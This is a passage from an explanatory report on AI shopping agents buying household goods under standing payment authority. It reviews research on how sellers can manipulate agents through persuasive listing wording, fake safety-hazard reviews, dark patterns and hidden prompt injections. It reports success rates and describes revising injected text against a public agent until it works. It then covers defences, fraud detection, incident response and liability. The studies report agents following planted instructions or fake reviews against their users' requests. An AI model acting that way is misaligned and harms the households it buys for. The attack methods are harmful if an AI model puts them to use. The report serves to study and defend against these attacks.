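| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Top best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

If these results carried over to detergent, a seller who claimed 100,000 customers could charge up to $24.28 for a $20 bottle before GPT-4o switched to the rival. The two sentences in the last row state the same fact, so GPT-4o accepted a 22% premium because of the phrasing alone.

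A test at equal prices would miss most of this. When prices matched, GPT-4o chose the product with "only a few left" 95% of the time, but it switched to a cheaper one to save less than 2%. The premiums also changed by up to eight points when the researchers reworded the task, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

Tuning a listing for agents can also help the buyer. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of listings rewritten for AI systems that rank products, found that the best rewrites kept the facts, brought out concrete features and made comparison easier. With a simple defence in place, the systems ranked listings higher for better content rather than for manipulation. A detergent listing that states the number of washes may win more orders from agents and also help the household. But the seller experiment by Besbes and colleagues showed that honest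 rewording can shift sales even when the product hasn't changed.

### False claims and false reviews

A dishonest seller can falsely claim to have 100,000 customers, and an agent reading the page usually can't check. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests in which attacks build up over many steps, planted persuasive text in search results and on product pages. The agents chose items priced close to the cheapest suitable one on clean pages, but chose items two to three times as expensive when the planted text was present. In one run, an agent that had seen a shirt for $13.71 chose one for $49.99.

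Reviews are an easier route, since a seller can post them on pages it doesn't control. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave models pages of reviews for travel services such as taxis and surf schools. A quarter of the reviews on each page were fakes that reported an invented safety hazard at the genuine businesses and recommended a fictitious competitor, but contained no instructions. Models recommended the competitor in 60.4% of cases, almost as often as when the researchers planted outright instructions (66.0%). When the fake reviews instead accused the same businesses of unethical conduct, the rate was only 8.2%, about the same as with fake praise.

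The hazard apparently works because models have learned to keep users away from danger, so they rule out the businesses that seem unsafe and only the attacker's remains. Susceptibility ranged from 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The researchers also tested the method on four publicly available browser agents, with 20 trials each on a live page. Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose the attacker's business in every trial, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%.

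One added instruction told the model to find independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds, and to distrust claims that came from a small minority of reviews or from accounts that resembled each other. In a test with three models, it cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. But the attacker in that test didn't adapt, and could have spread the false claim over more varied accounts. The instruction also delays the response to a genuine warning that only one customer has posted. For detergent, an official recall notice would be better evidence than any number of reviews.

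### A simulated market with dishonest businesses

Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The simulations included up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives proposals and pays. The customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything requested, and the benefit is the value of the order minus its price.

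The researchers compared honest business descriptions with ones that contained fake credentials, invented popularity, scare claims about competitors, or inserted instructions, which came in a weaker and a stronger version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although the stronger instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Inserted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and false advertising also increased its income.

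Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time. This gave the fastest business an advantage that the researchers put at 10 to 30 times. In some conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted false claims, never waited for another offer. A coffee seller could exploit this without lying, by answering faster than its rivals. A fairly simple remedy is for the agent's ordinary code to collect the replies until a deadline and show them to the model together.

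These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the whole market was synthetic. The differences between models are probably more useful to the household than the absolute results, because they show that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of shop.

### Pages that hurry or trap the agent

Dark patterns are page designs meant to steer people into something they didn't intend. Examples include countdown timers and pre-ticked delivery upgrades. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 600 generated tasks containing dark patterns and 100 copied from real websites. In the generated tasks, the patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. In the real ones, they worked on agents 55% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% for people.

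Cuvin and colleagues tested whole pages, with timers and buttons, and found that false urgency worked on agents in 50% to 88% of tasks. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tested one sentence against a price difference and found that "only a few left" was worth almost nothing. These results can both hold, because an agent may give little weight to scarcity and still click through a page built around it.

The trick of slipping extra items into the basket is more relevant to a household that reorders the same goods. It worked on people 55% of the time and on agents 50% to 86% of the time. Separate guard models and warnings in the agent's instructions helped only some of the time, and larger models that reasoned for longer tended to be more susceptible. The newest model in the study was GPT-5.

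### Instructions hidden in product data

Prompt injection goes further than persuasion, because the seller tries to replace the household's request with their own. The injected instructions may be too small to see, the same colour as the background, or in a part of the page that browsers don't display.

The weakness arises because the developer's rules, the household's request and the coffee seller's page reach the language model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends and train the model to ignore commands inside it, but training only makes the model more likely to ignore them, and nothing enforces it. A conventional database is safer in this respect because a program can pass it a customer's name as a separate value that the database will never run as a command.

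Filtering out every instruction wouldn't work either, because an agent has to follow honest ones, such as "choose a size" and "enter your postcode", to place an order. A model may also follow a planted instruction even if it can recognise the attack. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes injection as a problem a company can't solve once and leave behind.

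A signed mandate doesn't stop a product listing from manipulating an agent. For *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a shopping system on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it the same request for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. In ten normal trials, the system never ranked an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking plainly contradicted the user's request. The mandates remained valid throughout because AP2 checks what the user signed but can't check why the agent recommended it.

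The attack succeeded in all ten trials, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 100% (95% confidence interval). At 69%, ten successes in a row would still happen about 2.5% of the time, which is the cut-off for that interval. The study tested one request and one model from 2025, and it measured rankings rather than completed purchases. In this version of the process, a user was present and would have seen the shoes before signing. With standing spending authority, nobody sees the basket, so nothing catches a problem that the mandate doesn't check for.

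### Success rates against shopping and browser agents

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 3,168 attacked tasks in a working test shop. For the main results, the attacker could write only reviews, ratings and product details, as an ordinary reviewer or seller can. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

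Attacks worked best when the attacker's product was in the category the user wanted. Agents bought it in 71% to 79% of those runs, compared with 28% to 31% when the product was from another category. Successful swaps rarely disrupted the rest of the task, so a household would get the usual order confirmation but receive a different detergent.

Pictures can mislead agents too. In a small experiment with three packs of Diet Pepsi, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the image of the least popular pack and left the text alone. The agent then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it 23% of the time.

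Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, provide figures for newer models. They collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real pages up to September 2026, and first tried each one as found. If it failed, software revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. The last two columns separate revised attacks that aimed to change the agent's answer from those that aimed to make it take an action, such as altering a file or sending a message.

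| Model | As found | After revision | Changed the answer | Took an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

The pages came from many kinds of website, and stronger models have appeared since, so these figures aren't error rates for today's shopping agents. But the difference between the first two columns explains why studies disagree so much. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that, excluding one banking task, hand-written attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Fixed text rarely works on recent models, but text revised against a particular model often does. A seller can do this revision privately by running a publicly available agent on its own product page and changing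 the text until the attack works.

### What has turned up on live pages

Few sellers seem to be writing product listings to manipulate shopping agents yet. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. Many came from site owners trying to keep AI systems away from their content. Only 1,040 promoted products or other content, and those came from 35 hosts. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed unusual wording, and it did not cover false reviews.

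The number of malicious prompt injections may be growing. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google saw a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint, which ran its own scan, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The closest documented case to a manipulated purchase involves a fake seller. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a website imitated the documentation for a programming library. The site told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key and pay the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Neither report describes a listing in an ordinary shop that made a customer's agent buy the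 wrong goods. Such a case would be hard to spot, though, because the customer would see a normal order from a known shop.

### Defences and their costs

Shops can send agents structured data, with separate fields for the product code, price, size and return period, instead of a page of prose. A field that accepts only a number can't contain an instruction. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models summarising web pages followed planted instructions in up to 8% of runs when the page arrived as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when its structure was preserved. This is encouraging, but those pages still contained prose, and structured data usually includes free text such as a title. Some of the instructions Zscaler found were inside structured metadata. Structured data can also contain false numbers, and the household loses any details that the fields leave out.

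Another approach separates reading from deciding. One model reads the page and fills in a short form with the price, size and scent, but it can't pay. Ordinary code checks the form, and the part of the system that places the order never receives the page. A hidden command can then corrupt an entry in the form but can't directly start a purchase. The 74% result suggests that a model given one narrow question may catch commands that a shopping agent with more to do would obey, though that result doesn't come from a test of this design in a shop. The design requires an extra model call for each page and is less flexible with requests like "decent coffee", which don't fit on a form.

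Injection detectors screen each page before the agent reads it. Zendel and colleagues found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged 46% of planted instructions and Lakera Guard flagged 84%. But the two detectors missed 100% and 78% of the fake safety reviews, respectively, because those reviews contain no command to detect. Detectors can also raise false alarms, since Google found that many apparent injections on the web were articles about injection.

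Chen and colleagues measured the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. On HTML web pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4%, but its results imply that it missed about a fifth of attacks. The researchers' own small detector flagged 1.35% of harmless pages and missed about 2% of attacks. It cost $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models, but had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same collection.

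Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over an order. If an agent reads 20 pages to buy coffee and the errors are independent, a 1.35% rate gives a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 14% rate gives about a 95% chance. If the agent stopped at every alarm, the household would soon start ignoring them. Screening the 20 pages would cost less than half a cent with the small detector and between 38 cents and $3.61 with the general models.

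Approved product lists don't depend on recognising the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of injection defences, sorts shopping tasks by how much the user leaves open. "Buy a smart watch" lets the agent choose the product, while a request for two more of last month's T-shirt specifies it. If ordinary code rejects everything that isn't on the list, it blocks the same-category swaps that succeeded in over 70% of runs. But the household will miss cheaper new products until somebody updates the list.

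Price comparison would have caught the $49.99 shirt, but it is weaker against ordinary persuasion. Many of the premiums GPT-4o accepted were below 15%, so a rule that allows a 15% increase would not block them. Comparing more offers can also reduce the benefit to customers. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in one market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Ordinary code should therefore sort the offers and pass the model a few comparable ones. The lowest price may come from a fake shop, which is a reason to vet merchants first.

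Merchant vetting keeps the agent away from unknown websites but also rules out some bargains. It helps less on a marketplace, where the household may trust the platform but not every seller and reviewer on it. The attackers in the test shop needed only the access that sellers and reviewers have. Checking a review against its star rating helped in one test, where a contradictory rating cut an attack's success rate with GPT-5 from 56% to 19%. It made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an attacker who writes a fake review can choose a rating that matches it.

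### What the household's mandate would stop

The household's AP2 mandate limited the original permission to two named shops, a list of products and one unit per order. The table assumes that software outside the model enforces every condition.

| Manipulation | Original permission | AP2 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| A rival detergent's listing persuades the agent to switch | Passes | Stopped by the product list |
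| A hidden instruction orders six bags of coffee for $58 | Passes | Stopped by the quantity limit |
| A fake shop offers coffee at half price | Passes | Stopped by the shop list |
| The shop ticks express delivery, raising a $42 order to $54 | Passes | Passes |
| The usual coffee rises from $42 to $58 and gains a best-seller claim | Passes | Passes |
| A hidden instruction changes the delivery address | Passes | Passes, since the mandate sets no address |
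| Fake reviews call the usual detergent dangerous | The agent may buy a rival | The agent may buy nothing |

The product list prevents most of the harm here. A separate mandate for the coffee, with a maximum of $48.30 (15% above the last approved price), would also stop the express delivery and the price rise. The shop or wallet could refuse any address the household hasn't saved. Fake reviews could still leave the household without detergent, but it would notice and lose no money.

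These checks work only if the list is right. If the agent drafts the list after browsing the shops, a manipulated page can get the attacker's product onto it, and every later order for that product will pass. The household should instead pick the products from its own past orders.

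## How one fault spreads and how to stop it

A product list drawn from past orders protects the household only if those orders were right. An agent that bought the wrong detergent in January may treat it as the usual one in February and repeat the $12 mistake every month. The same mistake can reach other households whose agents use the same model. It can also pass from one agent to the next when several handle an order.

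### Repetition

How long an agent repeats a wrong order depends on which past orders it uses to choose the next one. If it reorders whatever it bought last, one scented bottle bought by mistake makes every later order wrong. If it instead buys the product that appears most often in its last six orders, one scented bottle still leaves five correct orders in the record, so the next order is right.

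The longer record causes trouble once most of the orders in it are mistakes. If a manipulated listing fooled the agent in the last four of those six orders, the agent will keep buying the scented liquid even after the seller has fixed the listing. The household would have to order the right liquid by hand four times to make it the majority again, which takes four months at one bottle a month.

The agent would be safer if it learned only from orders that a person chose or approved. The household's silence after an order is poor evidence that the order was right, because they may not have looked at the bottle.

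### Copying

Suppose 100,000 households use the same agent to reorder detergent every month, and a manipulated listing charges $30 for a bottle that costs $18 elsewhere. If 5% of the households' agents choose it, the loss each month is

100,000 × 0.05 × $12 = $60,000

or $720,000 over a year. The numbers are invented, but they show why spending limits miss this kind of fault. Every charge is $30, half of what the household allows per order. Spread over all the users, the loss is 60 cents each.

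The 5% could arise in two ways. The listing might fool each agent independently, perhaps because the shop shows products in a different order each time. About 5,000 households would then overpay every month, and the total would rarely be more than 3% away from $60,000. Or all the agents might react alike, with a 5% chance each month that the listing fools them. The loss would then be zero in most months and $1.2 million in about one month in 20. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second, a maker that tested its agent in a month with no losses would find nothing wrong. Real agents that share a model probably fall between these two cases.

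Copying also gives sellers more reason to tune a listing to a particular model. An extra $12 from one household wouldn't cover the cost of doing so, but $60,000 a month might.

Some shared agents already have far more users than this one. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, 10 million people in the US downloaded Muse in 40 days, shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged over $200. If a fault cost one in a thousand of those people $12 each, the total loss would be $120,000.

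The agent's maker has an advantage over any single household because it can look at many orders together. If 5% of detergent orders are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The person checking the sample would still have to recognise that $30 was too much.

### Chaining

One agent's output can become another's input. A research agent might read the manipulated listing and report that the usual price of laundry liquid is $30. The shopping agent sees only the report, so it can't notice anything odd about the listing. It buys the bottle, and a budgeting agent records $30 as the normal price. A rule that allows a 15% rise would now accept $34.50 instead of stopping at $20.70.

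Errors also add up along a chain. If four agents each pass on the right information 98% of the time, and no agent corrects another's mistakes, all four get it right in 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of orders. Adding an agent to check the work helps only if it can see the original data. The order should therefore include the product code, size and price as separate fields, and ordinary code should compare them with the shop's checkout before payment.

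### Fraud aimed at the permission

Criminals can also go after the standing permission directly, which suits them because no person has to approve the next purchase.

| Fraud | What the criminal does | Why standing authority helps | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake shop | Takes payment and sends nothing | Nobody looks at the website | A list of approved shops |
| Stolen token | Pays with a copied payment token | Small charges resemble the agent's own | A fresh security code for each payment |
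| Hijacked account | Logs in to the user's agent and changes the address or limits | The genuine agent does the buying | A new identity check before any change |
| Impersonated agent | Poses to a shop as a trusted agent | The shop expects software, not a person | Signed requests |
| Reused mandate | Presents one mandate to several shops | Each shop sees a valid permission | A shared record of what the mandate has paid for |

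The scam-detection service Ask Silver has found fraudulent websites imitating established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. The magazine argues that the industry has put much more work into verifying agents than into verifying sellers. PayPal, for example, automatically enrolled millions of its existing merchants to sell through AI services, treating their membership of its platform as a sign of legitimacy.

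Work on identifying agents is further along. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, asks in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) who or what is behind an agent's purchase and how to confirm it. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework to answer this across card networks and digital wallets. Each company will keep its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* (2026).

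Identity checks should make impersonation harder, but they don't protect against a hijacked account. The household's own agent places the order with a valid signature, so the order passes the check even though the coffee is going to someone else's address.

The risk is greater when customers give an agent their banking password, because the login may expose all the household's savings, far more than a capped card would. Hale (2026) reports in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that US banks have found agents they hadn't vetted inside customers' accounts. Royal Bank of Canada decided to block third-party personal agents from direct access to its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

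### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks said customers were keen on shopping agents but that standards and consumer safeguards hadn't kept up with the technology. They wrote that consumers "are unclear if AI will act in their interests", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers also worried about agents buying the wrong thing, spending too much or losing money to scams, and didn't know whom to turn to if that happened.

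Two of the risks in the report concern how agents pay. Some agents ask for the customer's card details and type them straight into websites, which gives up the protection of a restricted token. Agents might also steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. The banks have a commercial interest in raising this second risk because they earn money from card payments, but the concern is fair, since a household that pays a fake shop in stablecoins can't request a chargeback.

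Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* that the report also covers criminals who compromise or impersonate agents and merchants, and warns that merchants could face a surge of disputes. The report came out at about the same time as details of a serious security flaw in Muse. A flaw in a shared agent is another way for an attack to be copied, since an attacker who learns to exploit it can try it on every user.

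The banks want to discuss several proposals with policymakers, including disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction. They also want each purchase to have an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority they granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The household would need that record to prove it had asked for unscented detergent.

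### What the loss figures measure

The figures that people cite about fraud and shopping agents mostly measure payment fraud in general. All UK payment fraud cost £629 million in the first half of 2025, up 3% on a year earlier, according to UK Finance figures in NatWest Group's *Consumer protection*. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 3%, while losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, rose by 12%. UK Finance also found that purchase scams made up 71% of authorised push payment cases in 2024 and that 85% of purchase scams began online, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation*. These figures show that people often pay for goods from dishonest sellers, but not whether agents do so more or less often.

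American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* cites a survey of 500 fraud and security leaders in which businesses reported losing an average of $4.5 million a year to criminals who use AI. The figure doesn't cover losses by people whose shopping agents went wrong, and the survey was conducted by Darwinium, a company that sells fraud prevention.

The prominent numbers for agents themselves are forecasts rather than counts of cases. Mastercard reports that a majority of financial institutions expect fraud to increase significantly as agents make more purchases. Shikiar cites an estimate of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions through agents by 2030, which is a forecast of sales rather than fraud.

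### Why fraud systems misjudge agents

A bank's fraud system learns which patterns have preceded fraud from past payments, most of them made by people. An agent's legitimate coffee order at four in the morning can match one of those patterns, and the bank may decline it.

The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. A hijacked or manipulated agent may use the household's own token to spend the usual $30 a month at a familiar shop, so the charge doesn't look like theft. If the fault has already lasted several months, the wrong purchases are also part of the history the bank uses to judge the next one.

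*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, points out that payment systems give the same result for the same input and that fraud controls rely on this predictability. But an agent may choose different shops for the same request on different days. A bank that sees only the payments can't easily tell whether the agent found a better price or read a malicious page. Panellists at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could check what shoppers had delegated to agents, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

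Visa is adding separate identifiers to agents' purchases so that banks can apply different risk rules to them, according to its *Security and Trust*. A bank could then ignore the time of a purchase and check a new delivery address more closely, if the shop passes the address on. The identifiers won't help with an agent that types an ordinary card number into a web form, because its payment looks like a person's.

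### A detection system tested on simulated agents

*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested whether a fraud system does better when it has data on past behaviour and the agent's permission. Ogunsusi works on credit and fraud risk at American Express, but the study didn't use real customer data. It started with a public set of 1,296,675 synthetic card transactions, 7,506 of them fraudulent, and added 12,317 simulated attacks and 1,422 simulated agents, each with an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope.

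The system uses a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of fraud from features such as the amount compared with past spending, the time since the last purchase and whether it is night. It uses separate rules to check the agent's identity, limit and scope. It then approves the payment, sends it for review or rejects it.

To see what each kind of information contributed, Ogunsusi compared the model's F1 scores over ten runs. F1 combines precision, the share of fraud alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of frauds the model catches:

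F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With basic transaction data, the average was 52.1%. Adding behavioural features raised it to 67.5%, and adding information about the agent raised it only a little further, to 69.5%.

| Simulated attack | Detected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of delegated spending authority | 100% | Rejected all |
| Purchase outside the permitted scope | 100% | Rejected all |
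| Abnormal behaviour by an agent | 99.8% | Reviewed 97.8% |
| Impersonated agent | 99.7% | Reviewed 83.5%, rejected 16.2% |
| Compromised genuine agent | 72.3% | Reviewed 72.5%, approved 27.3% |

The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the simulation gave each agent a limit and a scope, and the rules checked those same fields. That is as simple as checking whether $61 is more than $60. The compromised agent is the more useful case because its credentials are valid, so the system has to assess its behaviour. More than a quarter of that agent's payments went through without review.

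The system automatically approved 34.9% of the fraudulent transactions in the evaluation. These accounted for only 17.3% of the fraudulent spending, so the frauds it missed were, on average, about two fifths the size of the ones it stopped. This suggests it would do worse in the detergent example, where every loss is small. Ogunsusi didn't test an overpriced product from a normal shop, which might be even harder to detect.

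The system also held or rejected 1.03% of legitimate transactions. At three orders a month, the household would have a legitimate order stopped about once every two years and eight months. Across 100,000 such households, about 3,090 legitimate orders would be stopped each month. All these rates depend on how the simulator generated the attacks, and real attackers would adapt to the system.

### From the first notice to the last affected user

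Suppose the household's agent pays $30 for the $18 bottle. The response should begin with a notice, sent as soon as the agent places the order, that shows the product, size, quantity, shop, address and full price. The wallet should build the notice from the shop's receipt, because the agent's own summary may contain the same mistake as the order.

The notice usually comes too late to stop the payment. Visa's *AI agents and security* says that in trials, business payments made with agents took well under five minutes, which cuts the time for catching fraud or errors from hours or days to minutes or even seconds. A household has more time to catch an error in a detergent order, because the shop still has to pack and ship it.

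Next, ordinary code should compare the order with the last one a person approved. The price per wash matters more than the price per bottle, since a shop can shrink the bottle. The code should also compare the number of packs bought in the past 90 days with the household's normal use. Here the price is 67% above the approved one, so the order fails.

The wallet should then pause the agent's payments until a person lifts the pause. If it blocked only that bottle, a manipulated agent might buy a different overpriced one. The maker should be more selective, because pausing every order would leave all 100,000 households waiting for detergent. It could block the suspicious listing first and pause the whole agent only if the fault appeared elsewhere. If the bad orders arrive evenly over a 30-day month, the loss would be about $2,000 if the maker noticed after a day and $14,000 if it noticed after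 a week.

If the household suspects more than a bad price, it should revoke both the payment token and the mandate. If it revokes only the token, the agent might use another payment method that the mandate allows, and if it revokes only the mandate, someone with access to the agent could still use the token at shops that don't ask for a mandate. A mandate's signature stays mathematically valid after the household revokes the mandate, so a shop has to check whether it has been revoked. A short expiry limits the damage if the shop doesn't check.

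The household should also sign the agent out of any shop that has a card saved. If a criminal may have taken over the agent's account, the household should do all this from another device and then change the password. It should keep the instructions, mandates and receipts, since deleting the agent's account could delete the evidence.

The household should cancel pending orders only after the agent can no longer buy anything. If it cancelled the detergent first, the agent might treat supplies as low and buy it again. Revoking a token doesn't necessarily undo a payment that the issuer has already approved, so someone has to cancel any unshipped orders with each shop. The household should also withdraw price-triggered requests, which might otherwise, months later, charge a card saved at the shop.

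Last, the maker should search for other affected users. It can look for orders of the same product from the same seller since the listing changed and compare each with what the user asked for. Some buyers may have wanted the $30 bottle. The maker should tell the others, even if most of them lost too little to complain. It should also warn the shop and other makers that use the same model, because it can search only its own users' orders. Before restarting the agent, it should rerun the old requests with the manipulated page included.

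### Subscriptions that outlast the token

If the agent has signed the household up to a subscription, revoking the agent's token may not stop the deliveries, because the merchant holds its own permission to charge. The merchant might use a card already saved in the household's account or a separate token that its payment processor created for later charges, and neither depends on the agent's token. If the merchant had stored the agent's token instead, revoking it would normally make the next charge fail.

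In the UK, a merchant's permission to keep charging a card is called a continuous payment authority. In *DRN 5833666*, the Financial Ombudsman Service found that a NatWest customer had most likely authorised the first payment to each of several retailers, using either an Apple Pay token or a check in the banking app. The ombudsman separately discussed principles for setting up continuous authorities, under which the merchant should make clear that it is using one and the customer should positively agree. If an agent accepts a pre-ticked "subscribe and save" box, it is hard to say whether the household agreed to anything.

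Even a successful block on payments may not end the subscription. The merchant could keep sending detergent and treat the unpaid bills as a debt, so the household has to cancel with the merchant as well. To do that, the household has to know that the subscription exists. A monthly charge will show up on the next few card statements, but an annual one may not appear for a year.

The simplest protection is to forbid the agent from starting subscriptions and to have the wallet or shop reject any basket that contains one. If the household has already allowed them, the agent's records should list each subscription separately from ordinary orders, with the merchant, the next charge date and how to cancel.

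## Who pays when a purchase is wrong

Whether a household gets its money back after an agent makes a wrong purchase depends on what went wrong, how the agent paid and where the household lives. Legislators wrote most of the rules for people, such as a cardholder who lends a card to a relative, and it's often unclear how those rules apply to software.

| Purchase | Unauthorised payment? | What the shop owes | What the household can recover |
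|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the agent's token to buy $140 of goods | Yes | Usually nothing to the household, though it may lose the sale in a chargeback | Normally everything on a credit card; by law, all but $50 on a debit card if it reports promptly |
| The agent spends $95 on coffee because the wallet failed to enforce the $60 limit | Probably not in the US; arguably in the EU and UK | US: what its returns policy promises. EU and UK: a refund if the household withdraws in time | The price of coffee it can return; perhaps more from whoever promised to enforce the limit |
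| The agent buys $20 of dishwasher tablets instead of laundry liquid | No | The same | The price, usually less return postage |
| A manipulated listing leads the agent to a genuine $30 bottle that costs $18 elsewhere | No | The same, and possibly compensation if the listing was false | At most the $12 difference, less postage |

### Credit and debit cards in the United States

The Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic payments from bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the detailed rules, Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for the rest, with official comments on both. If a digital wallet only stores card details, the type of card used determines which rules apply.

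Under Regulation Z, a payment is unauthorised if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A person has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to think that person may act for the cardholder. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if the unauthorised user ordered online with only the details printed on the card. The thief's $140 purchase should therefore cost the household nothing. An issuer might argue that a token with a one-time code identifies the user better than a card number does, but it could still charge the household at most $50.

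Debit cards offer less protection. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, summarises the limits. The customer can lose $50 if they report the payment within two days of discovering it and up to $500 if they report it within 60 days, with no cap after that. A slow report matters most if the thief keeps spending in the meantime. The major card networks go beyond both laws by promising zero liability for unauthorised transactions, so the household would often recover everything from a debit card too. But the money would already have left its account, whereas a credit card customer can usually withhold a disputed amount.

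### Giving an agent access to the money

The $95 coffee order is harder. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer, quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, covers transfers made by someone else without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. But it excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", such as a card or PIN, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds their authority, and makes the consumer "fully liable". Regulation Z's comments contain nearly the same rule. If the household lent a babysitter its card with a $60 limit and the babysitter spent $95, the household would owe all $95.

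A bank could treat the company that runs the agent the same way as the babysitter. The bank could also argue that the agent is only a tool, so the household made the payment itself. The appeals court took a similar view of Perplexity's assistant, though under an anti-hacking law. The household would reply that it gave a restricted token to software, not to a person, and never authorised $95.

Lawyers who write for the industry expect different results. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a bank payment is presumed authorised once the consumer has given an agent the credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Goodwin adds that "apparent authority" arguably leads to the same result for credit cards. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the question open for both kinds of payment. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that shopping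 agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

The household's one advantage is that the bank has to prove its customer authorised the payment. But the household also has $95 worth of coffee, and under either regulation a payment isn't unauthorised if the customer benefits from it. The household would probably do better to return the coffee, or to claim against the wallet company that promised to enforce the limit.

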